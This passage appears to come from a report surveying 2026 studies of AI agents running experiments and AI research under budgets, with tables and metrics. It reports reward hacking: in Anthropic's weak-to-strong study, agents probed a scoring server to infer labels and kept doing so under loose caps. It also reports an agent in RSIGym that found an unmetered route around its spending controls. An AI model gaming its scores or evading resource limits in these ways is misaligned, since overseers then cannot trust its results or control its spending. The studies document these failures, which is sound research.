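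Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, and the format check limited GPT-5 to experiments that the equipment could carry out. Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates from the six rounds. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the required amount of buffer to make room for other chemicals, which took the reactions over their permitted volume. The team then tightened the check. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so the plate produced no protein.

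The conditions changed from round to round, often because people changed them.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 worked without example recipes or earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 had the first round's results |
| 3 | 64 | Staff began to stock chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | GPT-5 gained a computer, internet access, fuller data and a paper on the best earlier recipe; staff improved the DNA and lysate |
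| 5 | 62 | The approach stayed much the same |
| 6 | 128 | The team selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that experts had written |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports totals of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the six rounds alone, so the larger totals presumably include other plates from the same six months.

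### Where the saving came from

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698. It also produced 3.04 grams per litre, up from 2.39.

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The earlier recipe cost $1,676 a litre, and the new one costs about $1,283 (422 × 3.04). At the earlier yield, the new mixture would have made protein for about $535 a gram. The higher yield lowered that to $422, so the cheaper mixture and the higher yield mattered about equally.

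GPT-5 probably deserves little credit for the lower cost per litre. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, and the new recipe uses less of both. But under the standard protocol, the robots put the same amounts of lysate and DNA into every reaction, while GPT-5 varied the other ingredients. The higher yield is easier to attribute to GPT-5's designs, though not entirely, because staff had improved the lysate and DNA before the fourth round. The figure for the earlier recipe also came from another group's publication, so differences between the two groups' materials may have affected the comparison.

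People also prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the machines, and reformulated solutions that the robots dispensed inaccurately. They tested the most promising recipes by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. GPT-5 was in effect requesting a larger budget when its notebook entries kept suggesting new chemicals. The team asked it to rank them and bought the ones they could find on the market. Several of these ended up in the best recipes.

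The result may not carry over to other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best recipes on twelve others. A standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a second assay detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that the study covers one protein and one cell-free system, and that improving the protocols and handling the chemicals required human oversight.

### An instrument with approved limits

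Ginkgo's format check restricted what GPT-5 could order, but people still decided how many plates to run. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a person approves a campaign's limits and the agent then works within them without asking again. Their laboratory at the University of Toronto used an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by mass.

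The reaction joins two molecules of *p*-toluidine to make a dye. The experiment compared oxidants, the chemicals that drive the reaction, to find which produces the most dye. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four strengths, and chemists reviewed the plan. Four controls brought the total to 28 wells. People prepared the plate by hand, so the agent was in charge only of measuring and interpreting the results. Each measurement uses one injection from a well into the instrument.

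Before the campaign began, the agent drafted its limits and a researcher approved them. The limits covered the goal, the measure of success, the instrument settings, the volume of each injection, the number of injections and the wells the agent could use. The agent had already submitted 11 single injections, which did not count towards the limit on the number of injections.

| Operation | What it required |
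|---|---|
| Reading the project's records and analysing data | Access to the project |
| Starting a campaign | A researcher's approval of its limits |
| Measuring a well within an approved campaign | Automatic checks on the well, settings, remaining budget and instrument |
| Registering a plate or ordering a single injection outside a campaign | A switch that a researcher had turned on |
| Approving a campaign, exceeding its budget or deleting records | The agent could not do these |

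The agent made 465 calls to its software tools during the campaign, and the automatic checks refused or delayed 12 of them. One refusal stopped an injection because a researcher had not yet turned on the switch, so the agent posted a request in the project's chat room. The other refusals had practical causes, such as a full queue or another session using the instrument. During one stretch of eight hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

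The agent found that potassium permanganate at the highest strength made the most dye. Three chemists agreed with its identification of the product, and a separate analysis of the same measurements also ranked that well first. The agent noticed two wells where the sample had probably failed to transfer. It also did not treat the loss of *p*-toluidine as evidence of dye production, since some oxidants used up nearly all of it while making little dye.

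This campaign could not show whether the agent chose wells efficiently, because the researcher had told it to measure all of them. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record without a new approval. The campaign used only 20 injections, but afterward the limits could still be changed without going through the approval step.

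#### Replaying the plate

Liu and colleagues tested the agent's choices on a simulated instrument, which returned the stored result for a well only when the agent picked that well. They ran 23 of these campaigns, with limits of 1 to 28 injections.

With one or two injections, the agent never identified the best well. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more it always succeeded. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. Measuring the 28 wells in random order would take 14.5 injections on average to reach it.

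Random order is an easy standard to beat, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Every permanganate well produced far more dye than any well with another oxidant, so a student could find the best well quickly by testing each oxidant once at a randomly chosen strength, then testing the best oxidant's other three strengths. A quarter of the time, the first six tests include the best well, at position 3.5 on average. Otherwise it comes seventh, eighth or ninth. The overall average is 0.25 × 3.5 + 0.75 × 8, or about 6.9 injections. The agent's choices were sensible, but a student using this simple rule would have done about as well.

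A larger budget also made the agent slower to find the answer. In the one campaign with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it went through the wells in sequence and didn't reach the best one until its 21st injection. That may have been reasonable, because its instructions also asked it to rank the oxidants. A group that mainly wants a quick answer should probably say so when it sets the budget.

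### Finding good designs and learning from them

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tests agents on six campaigns built from published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science.

Each campaign has *R* rounds of *b* experiments, so the agent's budget is *R* × *b* experiments. In each round the agent orders a batch from a fixed list of candidates and sees the results before the next round. The laboratory software enforces the batch size, rejects repeated experiments and records every accepted order in a ledger.

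| Campaign | Rounds × batch | Budget | Candidates | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease (an enzyme that cuts DNA or RNA) | 4 × 96 | 384 | 20,000 | 1.9% |
| Biosensor | 3 × 10 | 30 | 677 | 4.4% |
| Oxygen-producing catalysts | 4 × 48 | 192 | 3,419 | 5.6% |
| Suzuki reaction (joins carbon-based molecules) | 4 × 48 | 192 | 2,764 | 6.9% |
| Catalysts that turn CO₂ into propylene | 3 × 20 | 60 | 736 | 8.2% |
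| Magnetic alloys | 4 × 16 | 64 | 604 | 10.6% |

An agent has to pass two tests. It passes the discovery test if enough of the designs it chose to measure were good. For the learning test, the agent submits a program that predicts how good a design will be, and the program has to rank designs that the agent could not order for measurement.

In the biosensor campaign, 58 of the 677 candidates meet the standard for a good design. The agent orders 30 designs, and 21 of them (70%) must be good, whereas 30 random choices would include about 2.6 good designs on average. An agent with only three good designs in its first batch of ten would need 18 from the remaining 20. Agents averaged a 70% success rate in the first round of successful trials, but in unsuccessful trials they reached that rate only in the last round, too late to make up the difference.

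The biosensor agent's program must then rank 332 unseen designs. Wen and Liu score the top *k* places of the ranking with

NDCG@*k* = (1/*Z*) × Σ max(*yᵢ* − τ, 0) / log₂(*i* + 1),

where the sum runs over places *i* = 1 to *k*. Here *yᵢ* is the true quality of the design in place *i*, and τ is a baseline below which a design earns nothing. Dividing by *Z* gives a perfect ranking a score of 1. A good design counts in full in first place, half as much in third and a third as much in seventh, so the program gains most by putting the best designs at the top. For the biosensor, *k* is 20 and the pass mark is 0.70.

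An agent can find enough good designs and still fail the learning test. On the biosensor campaign, a simple rule that ignores every result it receives does this.

#### Results

Wen and Liu gave ten combinations of model and agent software three attempts at each campaign. The best, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex software, passed 13 of its 18 trials (72%). Claude Opus 5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code passed 67%. Together, the ten combinations passed 51 of 180 trials.

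The magnetic alloys were hardest, with 5 passes in 30 attempts. Good alloys occur in two separate regions of the list, but earlier publications point to only one. An agent that finds only that region earns a discovery score of at most 0.25, and passing requires 0.60. In 9 of the 30 attempts, the agent never reached the other region.

Of the 129 failed trials, 29 failed only discovery, 34 failed only learning and 66 failed both. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked unseen nucleases very well and found 195 good ones, more than the required 190. But many were near-copies, and they covered only 142 families when 175 were required. A laboratory that wanted several different leads would have wasted part of its budget.

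The experiments in five of the campaigns had already been done, so the software looked up the results. The propylene campaign used a model trained on the original study's data. Agents therefore couldn't try anything outside the lists, and some of the results might have been in the training data of an agent's model. The software blocked known sources of the answers on the internet, but it could not remove anything the agent's model had memorized. The best agents still did well on a difficult kind of search while measuring only a small fraction of the candidates.

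### When each experiment takes half a year

In most of these campaigns, results come back immediately or within hours, so an agent can recover from a poor first choice. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tested agents where recovery is much harder, in a simulated greenhouse with four compartments and one year to work.

The agent chooses the temperature, lighting, carbon dioxide and ventilation settings for each crop. A crop takes 180 days, plus two for cleaning, and the agent learns the crop's profit only at the end. The rules allow 16 experiments, but each compartment has time for only two full crops, so the agent can complete at most eight. Stopping a crop early frees its compartment but wastes the crop. The agent doesn't know the plant variety's characteristics or the building's exact properties. At the end of the year it recommends one set of conditions, which the software scores in three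 years of weather the agent has not seen.

Ding and Feng ran three low-cost models on 48 simulated sites and compared their results with those of a version of Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method that uses past results to estimate which experiment is most worth trying next. The scores are average profits in euros per square metre.

| Method | Before experiments | After one year |
|---|---|---|
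| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

The optimiser began with a standard grower's setting, which scores 29.34 without any experiments, and Ding and Feng had tuned the optimiser on other simulated sites. The language models had neither advantage. In a pilot, an earlier version of the optimiser without this preparation finished 7.30 euros below the standard setting. The comparison therefore favours an optimiser with knowledge of greenhouses over general-purpose models without it, and does not show that Bayesian optimisation is better in general. In Autonomous Science Bench, the Bayesian method from the original propylene study found only about four of the seven good catalysts it needed.

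The optimiser also improved more during the year, gaining 4.28 euros against 1.27 to 2.65 for the models, so the agents' starting point does not explain the whole difference. The models nearly always planted one set of crops, waited for all of them to finish, and then planted a second. They could have left a compartment empty until midseason and used early readings from the other crops to decide what to plant there. The optimiser staggered its crops this way, but access to the early readings didn't improve its final recommendations, so better scheduling alone might not have helped the models much.

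Ding and Feng also checked whether the models had misread good evidence. They gave the records from finished campaigns to other models and to the optimiser's recommendation step. None produced significantly better recommendations, so the original models' weakness more likely lay in their choice of experiments.

These results are weak evidence of how the best agents would perform. GLM-5.3 Flash passed only 2 of 18 trials in Autonomous Science Bench, against 13 for GPT-6 Astra. The greenhouse simulator also hasn't been matched to a real greenhouse, and the optimiser's lead shrank when Ding and Feng assumed that more heat passed through the side walls. The study does show that a limit on the number of experiments can matter less than the time each one takes. Raising the limit from 16 to 100 would not have given these agents a third full crop in any compartment.

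### A search that went wrong and recovered

Google has tested agents on experiments that take one to two weeks, with enough samples in each round for the agents to correct a bad idea in the next. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes a search for aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that stick to a chosen protein. The agents could test about 1,000 candidates in each of three rounds, at $1 to $3 per candidate, so a full round would cost roughly $1,000 to $3,000.

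One target was myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The agents first concentrated on a family of folded strands that bound strongly to it. But many of those strands also stuck to other proteins, and the share of binders specific to myoglobin fell from 75.0% to 19.1%. The agents identified the problem from the laboratory data and changed their design rules, which brought the share back up to 72.4%. This is still slightly below the starting share, so the episode is better evidence that agents can correct a mistaken search than that they improved specificity. The correction also depended on an experiment that tested for binding to other proteins. If the laboratory had measured only how strongly the strands bound to myoglobin, the agents could have kept making the same mistake while their scores improved.

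In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* announced this work and a system for running the laboratory robots. It also reported that Google's agents had found molecules that bind tightly to proteins involved in cancer. In *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper, 张 (2026) describes the robot system, VERID. It keeps an up-to-date digital model of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending a command, it checks for problems such as a collision, an empty well or the wrong container. Google calls the system a research prototype. According to 张, people still review the molecular sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

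### Choosing a question

In all of these studies, people chose the goal. They also defined the search space, which was a list of candidates, a stock of chemicals or a range of greenhouse settings, although GPT-5 could suggest additions. Agents can find good answers after testing a small part of such a space. Research also requires deciding which questions are worth asking, and there is much less evidence that agents can do this.

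The most direct evidence comes from *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026). The team's laboratory in Japan studies nitrogen-vacancy centres, defects in diamond where a nitrogen atom sits beside a missing carbon atom. Microwave pulses can change each defect's spin, a quantum property, and a laser can read it. People built the apparatus, described it to the agents, and set limits such as maximum voltage and power. A safety agent had to approve experiments before they ran.

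Several agents proposed research questions, and a principal investigator agent judged them. It rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours because they repeated known results, contained errors, lacked significance or could not be tested on the apparatus. The proposers kept returning to the same few ideas, so a manager agent told them to avoid those. The principal investigator eventually picked one rejected idea as promising, and a revised version became the project.

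#### The question and its answer

Microwave pulses affect each spin in a large group slightly differently, and the instrument measures only the group's average response. Suppose a physicist wants to predict that response for any sequence of up to *L* pulses that differ only in phase (their timing within the microwave cycle). How many different sequences must the physicist measure first?

The original proposal showed that 8*L*² + 6*L* + 1 measurements would be enough for sequences of *L* pulses. The principal investigator then proved that the exact number needed is *L*² + 1, provided that each spin's errors stay the same throughout a sequence. For three pulses, this reduces the number from 91 to 10. With fewer than ten measurements, two different groups of spins could give the same results in all of them and still respond differently to an unmeasured sequence.

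The agents then designed an experiment to test the law. The principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation between known measurements would have predicted the same results, so a success would not have supported the new law in particular. The second design used ten measurements to predict four others, and the law's predictions differed from those of two interpolation methods.

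#### A result the agents didn't accept

The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed some of the controls. The signal had been drifting, and it jumped at 11:48 a.m., when someone in the laboratory switched on the lights. The principal investigator declared the run inconclusive. The agents changed how they collected the data but kept the same criteria.

The final six-hour run passed every test. The law predicted that a combination of the four withheld measurements would equal 39.7 ± 1.3 thousandths of the instrument's counting unit. The measured value was 40.0 ± 0.4, while both interpolation methods predicted zero.

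The agents did much more than pick from a list. They found a question, proved an exact answer, and rejected a favourable result because the controls had failed. But people had narrowed the choice of question considerably by asking for a theoretical contribution to information science in which physics was essential, with a prediction that this diamond apparatus could test. The experiment also checked only sequences of three pulses. This was one project on one apparatus, and the manuscript's reviewers were also AI agents. It is still unclear how often agents would choose a worthwhile question if given a freer brief.

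### Building an instrument

The agents in the diamond study wrote software to control the apparatus and improved how it took measurements, but they did not build it. *An AI scientist for autonomous quantum microscopy of magnetic minerals* (2026) reports a similar division of work on a commercial microscope that uses the same kind of defect to map magnetic fields. The agents read the manuals and wrote tools to operate the microscope's six hardware interfaces. Researchers prepared the samples, made any physical changes and remained responsible for safety.

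Writing such tools lets an agent use equipment that nobody has already connected to it, but it doesn't give the equipment any new physical ability. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) comes closer to making hardware, since its platform includes a 3D-printed vial holder. The robot arm and pipetting robot were commercial products, though, and a plastic holder is much simpler than a new kind of sensor or microscope.

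Designing a new instrument is harder to fit within a fixed list of experiments, because builders often don't know at the start which parts they will need or which designs will fail. People could still supply a workshop, a parts budget and someone to approve unusual orders, but none of these studies tried that. Mansouri and colleagues expect greater autonomy in science to depend on better instruments as well as better reasoning, and suggest that people may spend more of their time extending what experiments can do.

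## What have agents achieved with fixed compute, time and money?

Most research on AI models needs only computers, data and other models. A principal can supply all of these through a few metered accounts. An agent can often test an idea within hours, so it is practical to run the same agent on a small budget and then a large one, and compare the results.

### The automated alignment researchers

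In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that nine of its Claude agents had far outperformed two of its researchers on a problem in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model learns from data labelled by a weak one. Researchers use this setup to imitate a situation people may one day face, having to train systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the study, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes it in detail.

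The models in the experiment had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Let *W* be the weak model's accuracy, *C* the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels, and *S* its accuracy when it has only the weak model's help. The score is the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

For example, if *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

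The two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in all, and reached 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace, training code, the researchers' earlier methods, and access to a server that scored its submissions. The agents shared a forum and a code store, and chose their own ideas and experiments. One of their methods, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched the way the strong model already grouped them.

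People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from, such as reweighting the data. These few words of guidance made a large difference. Without them, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the researchers' score.

The work cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic gives this as the final cost, and neither account mentions a spending limit, so the study does not show how the agents would have planned under one. The company supplied the computers and could have stopped the work, so the agents were not acquiring resources autonomously.

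The comparison with the researchers favors the agents, which had 800 hours against perhaps 112 for two people working eight-hour days. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, so they could gradually tune their methods to the test data. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. Anthropic says it disqualified the attempts to game the score that it detected. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed such tricks only when the cap was very tight, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the tricks.

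The best method still worked fairly well on other kinds of data, scoring 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the infrastructure that trains its commercial models. Performance improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97. They suspect that they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's own preferences between replies, which the method relies on. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with, which may be absent in another setting.

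### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger study, in which Claude agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. The agents worked on one behaviour at a time, searching the literature, proposing a method, training a model and testing it. Depending on the behaviour, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

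Anthropic compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise methods. On deception, six researchers closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents closed 85%. However, Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The researchers could not test and revise their methods, whereas the agents submitted more than 150 attempts in one run. The comparison therefore reflects the agents' budget for testing as well as differences in skill.

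This study also gives better evidence about production models than the April one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might well need.

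### Two questions without an automatic score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents less well-defined problems. They used the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

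Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate GPU credits, its own computer and internet access. It could check its remaining time and money at any point, and its instructions encouraged it to use what was left.

The agents did almost all the engineering without help. One of them repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and recognised their own early ideas in the agents' first hypotheses. But they rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The personas agent had spent just over a third of its model credits, and the tables agent about 40%.

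Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five failures.

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable result needs. They tested ideas on small, handpicked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
2. They did not find creative ways round problems. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
3. They did not abandon failing projects. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such method could work.
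4. They had little sense of their resources. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
5. They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection, and one agent never used the paid review that the team had bought for it.

To check whether the problem was specific to one model or its software, the team repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another, and only then began to test a candidate on a larger scale. That left a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The agent found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial ones, but its experiments were still too small, it made no new contribution,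 and an AI reviewer rejected its drafts.

### Was money the limiting factor?

Money did not limit the two Opus 4.8 runs, since each agent could have more than doubled its spending on the model. The GPT-5.6 Sol run is harder to interpret, because with another $3,000 that agent might have tested its final candidate properly or might have run more small experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues believe that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. The graders objected to the choice of data and experiments, not the number, and the original authors had helped set budgets they thought sufficient. But those authors had worked on their own papers for months and used far more GPU time. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another study of agents that do research and write it up, also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck.

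More reasoning did help. When Opus 4.8 worked on the same questions in trial runs with its reasoning mode off, its papers were so poor that the team did not ask the original authors to review them. This suggests that the agents would have gained more from thinking harder about each experiment than from a larger budget. Reasoning also costs money, though, so the result does not show that resources never matter.

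The task may also have encouraged poor work, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. A principal might have preferred that the agents briefly describe the failed approaches and return the unspent credits, about $1,800.

The sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. But some of the faults, such as the page count and the personas paper's lack of figures in its main text, do not depend on a grader's taste.

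Stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Two tests from late 2026 give different impressions of how far newer models have come.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test from October in which recent frontier models tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The test covered only one invention, but a shortage of money probably doesn't explain the result.

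By contrast, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026) reports a December result in which the model chose experiments well. In the TasteVal test, a model proposes experiments and a separate coding agent runs them. Across eight AI research tasks, Opus 5.5 matched the best human result with about 43% of the experimental resources. Choosing what to try next was one of Opus 4.8's main weaknesses, so this may be real progress, although the test covers only that part of research.

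### When spending is part of the problem

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a research environment that shows the agent what everything costs. The agent works on a small computer without a GPU. It orders training, testing, access to other models and extra compute from outside services, using a single key tied to its budget.

1. The agent sends a request with its key.
2. The service checks with a central system that the key permits the request and still has money on it.
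3. The service does the work, tells the agent the cost and records it in an itemised ledger.
4. Once the money runs out, the system refuses any more paid work and stops training that is still in progress.

The agent can check its balance at any time and must decide how much to spend on making training data, on training and on testing. Meng and colleagues pay for the agent's own thinking separately. They stopped and excluded one run in which Claude Opus 5 found an unmetered way to access other models.

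In the main experiment, from October 2026, six agents tried to improve the same system. It consisted of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, and a harness, the program through which the model uses tools. The agents could change the training data, the training settings and the harness. They had $500 for each of five benchmarks, which covered software repair, work at a computer's command line, competition mathematics, science questions and office-style tasks. If *s₀* is the system's first score on a benchmark and *s* its last, the agent has closed

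(*s* − *s₀*) / (1 − *s₀*)

of the gap to a perfect score. The RSI-Index is the average of this figure over the five benchmarks. Opus 5, for example, raised the mathematics score from 0.317 to 0.978 and so closed 97% of that gap.

| Agent's model | RSI-Index | Spent, out of $2,500 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.481 | $1,910 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.453 | $2,084 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.434 | $1,096 | 39.2 |
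| GPT-6 Astra | 0.409 | $1,343 | 19.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.332 | $862 | 17.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.208 | $162 | 16.0 |

Meng and colleagues conclude that spending does not explain the ranking. That is fair for the top four agents, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent less than GPT-6 Astra and ranked higher. Across all six, however, the two agents that spent most came first and second, and the two that spent least came last. Spending may not have caused the better scores, because an agent that keeps diagnosing failures will also keep finding things to spend money on. GPT-6 Sol used only 6.5% of its money, leaving $2,338 unspent, and on two of the benchmarks it submitted a system without completing a single test of it.

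Meng and colleagues compared versions of the same systems, and in eight of ten cases the version with more training scored lower than the one with less training or none. These were small tests, and DeepSeek's training on the software benchmark clearly improved its score.

Two further runs on the command-line benchmark show how much results can depend on what an agent spends its budget on. In one, Opus 5 could change only the training data and had no internet access. It spent $469 training nine versions and submitted one that scored 7.9%, below the starting system's 10.5%. In the other, Opus 5 worked with a different model, leaving its weights unchanged and improving an existing harness. One problem it found was that the system accepted claims that work was complete without checking them. The score rose from 30.3% to 40.8%.

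#### Doubling the money

Meng and colleagues also gave two of the agents $1,000 instead of $500 on two benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra had slightly more successes on both, with 7 more in 300 attempts at software repair and 5 more in 267 attempts at command-line tasks. Opus 5 improved more than that at software repair, but on command-line tasks it spent $869 instead of $440 and its score fell by six percentage points. With one run for each combination, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

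None of the agents with $1,000 spent all of it, nor did Opus 5 spend all of the $500 it had at the command line. A spending limit can still affect an agent that never reaches it, because the agent may plan more expensive experiments when it sees a larger balance. Opus 5 evidently did something like this, and the more expensive plan turned out no better.

### What larger budgets bought

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) found even less benefit from extra resources, with an older model. The benchmark takes five prize-winning or highlighted papers and removes each paper's new method, leaving the data, the tests and the older methods it had beaten. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones. An agent using GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 of model use, and tried each task three times. It succeeded in only one of the 15 runs, though in that run it also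 beat the original paper's method.

Progress typically stopped after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. The agent spent the extra time on retries, debugging and experiments much like those it had already run.

They also tried telling the agent the main idea of the missing method. It still failed to beat the older methods, which suggests that GPT-5 had more trouble carrying out ideas than finding them. On one task, the method was supposed to generate artificial experience to train a learning system. The agent described the method correctly, but its program never generated this experience, so the system trained without it. A few months later, the Opus 4.8 agents of Kirgis and colleagues had roughly the opposite difficulty. They could run the experiments but chose poor ones. The tasks differ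 too much for a firm comparison, but an agent's main weakness can evidently change from one generation of models to the next, and this also changes what extra money would buy.

Larger budgets helped on FrontierML, a benchmark that the company Induction Labs published in October 2026. Its 21 tasks range from training language models to computer use and games (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 481*). The agent gets a wallet of $10, $50 or $200 and 12 hours on a computer without a GPU. It can spend the money on computing, data and the use of other models. At the end it submits a working model, which Induction Labs tests on hidden data that differs somewhat in kind from the samples the agent received.

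| | Score with $10 | Score with $200 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 58.8 | 13.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | 29.6 | 4.1 |

EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) adds that Opus 5.5 scored 52.4 with $50. Its score rose by about three points with each doubling of the budget, both below and above $50, so each extra point cost more as the budget grew. Going from $10 to $50 added 7 points, at about $6 each, and going from $50 to $200 added 6.4 points, at about $23 each. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the models with freely available weights, gained about one point per doubling.

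The earlier *RE-Bench* compared AI agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under various time limits. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but the experts gained more from additional time. On FrontierML, by contrast, Opus 5.5 gained more from additional money than the human did, though it started lower and had more room to improve. With $200, it scored only slightly higher than the human had with $10.

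Extra money can achieve so little partly because agents tend to spend it on variations of one idea. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 attempts at one ResearchGym task and found the same method under different names in all of them. In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, 98% of the proposed remedies for flattery used one published technique. Repeating a good technique with small changes can be sensible, and those agents did make progress. But if the shared idea is wrong, the principal pays a hundred times as much for a hundred versions as for one and learns little more. The vague starting directions in the April study were a simple way to keep the nine agents from all working on the same idea.

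### Why a score makes money useful

A simple model helps explain why agents did so much better on weak-to-strong supervision than on the two unpublished papers. In this model, the quality of each attempt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a reliable score lets the agent keep the best of *n* attempts, the expected quality is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 for one attempt, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for ninety-nine. If the agent cannot tell good attempts from bad and submits one at random, the expected quality stays at 0.5 however many it makes.

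Judging a research paper falls somewhere between these cases. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent an AI reviewer, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But it listed serious and trivial faults together, and the agents treated them as equally important. It also never recommended acceptance, so its verdicts gave the agents little idea of which direction was more promising. Both final papers were bad, so the study cannot show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

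Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. The April result supports this for problems with a trustworthy score. The unpublished papers give it little support for other problems, because their agents had money to try many more ideas but did not.

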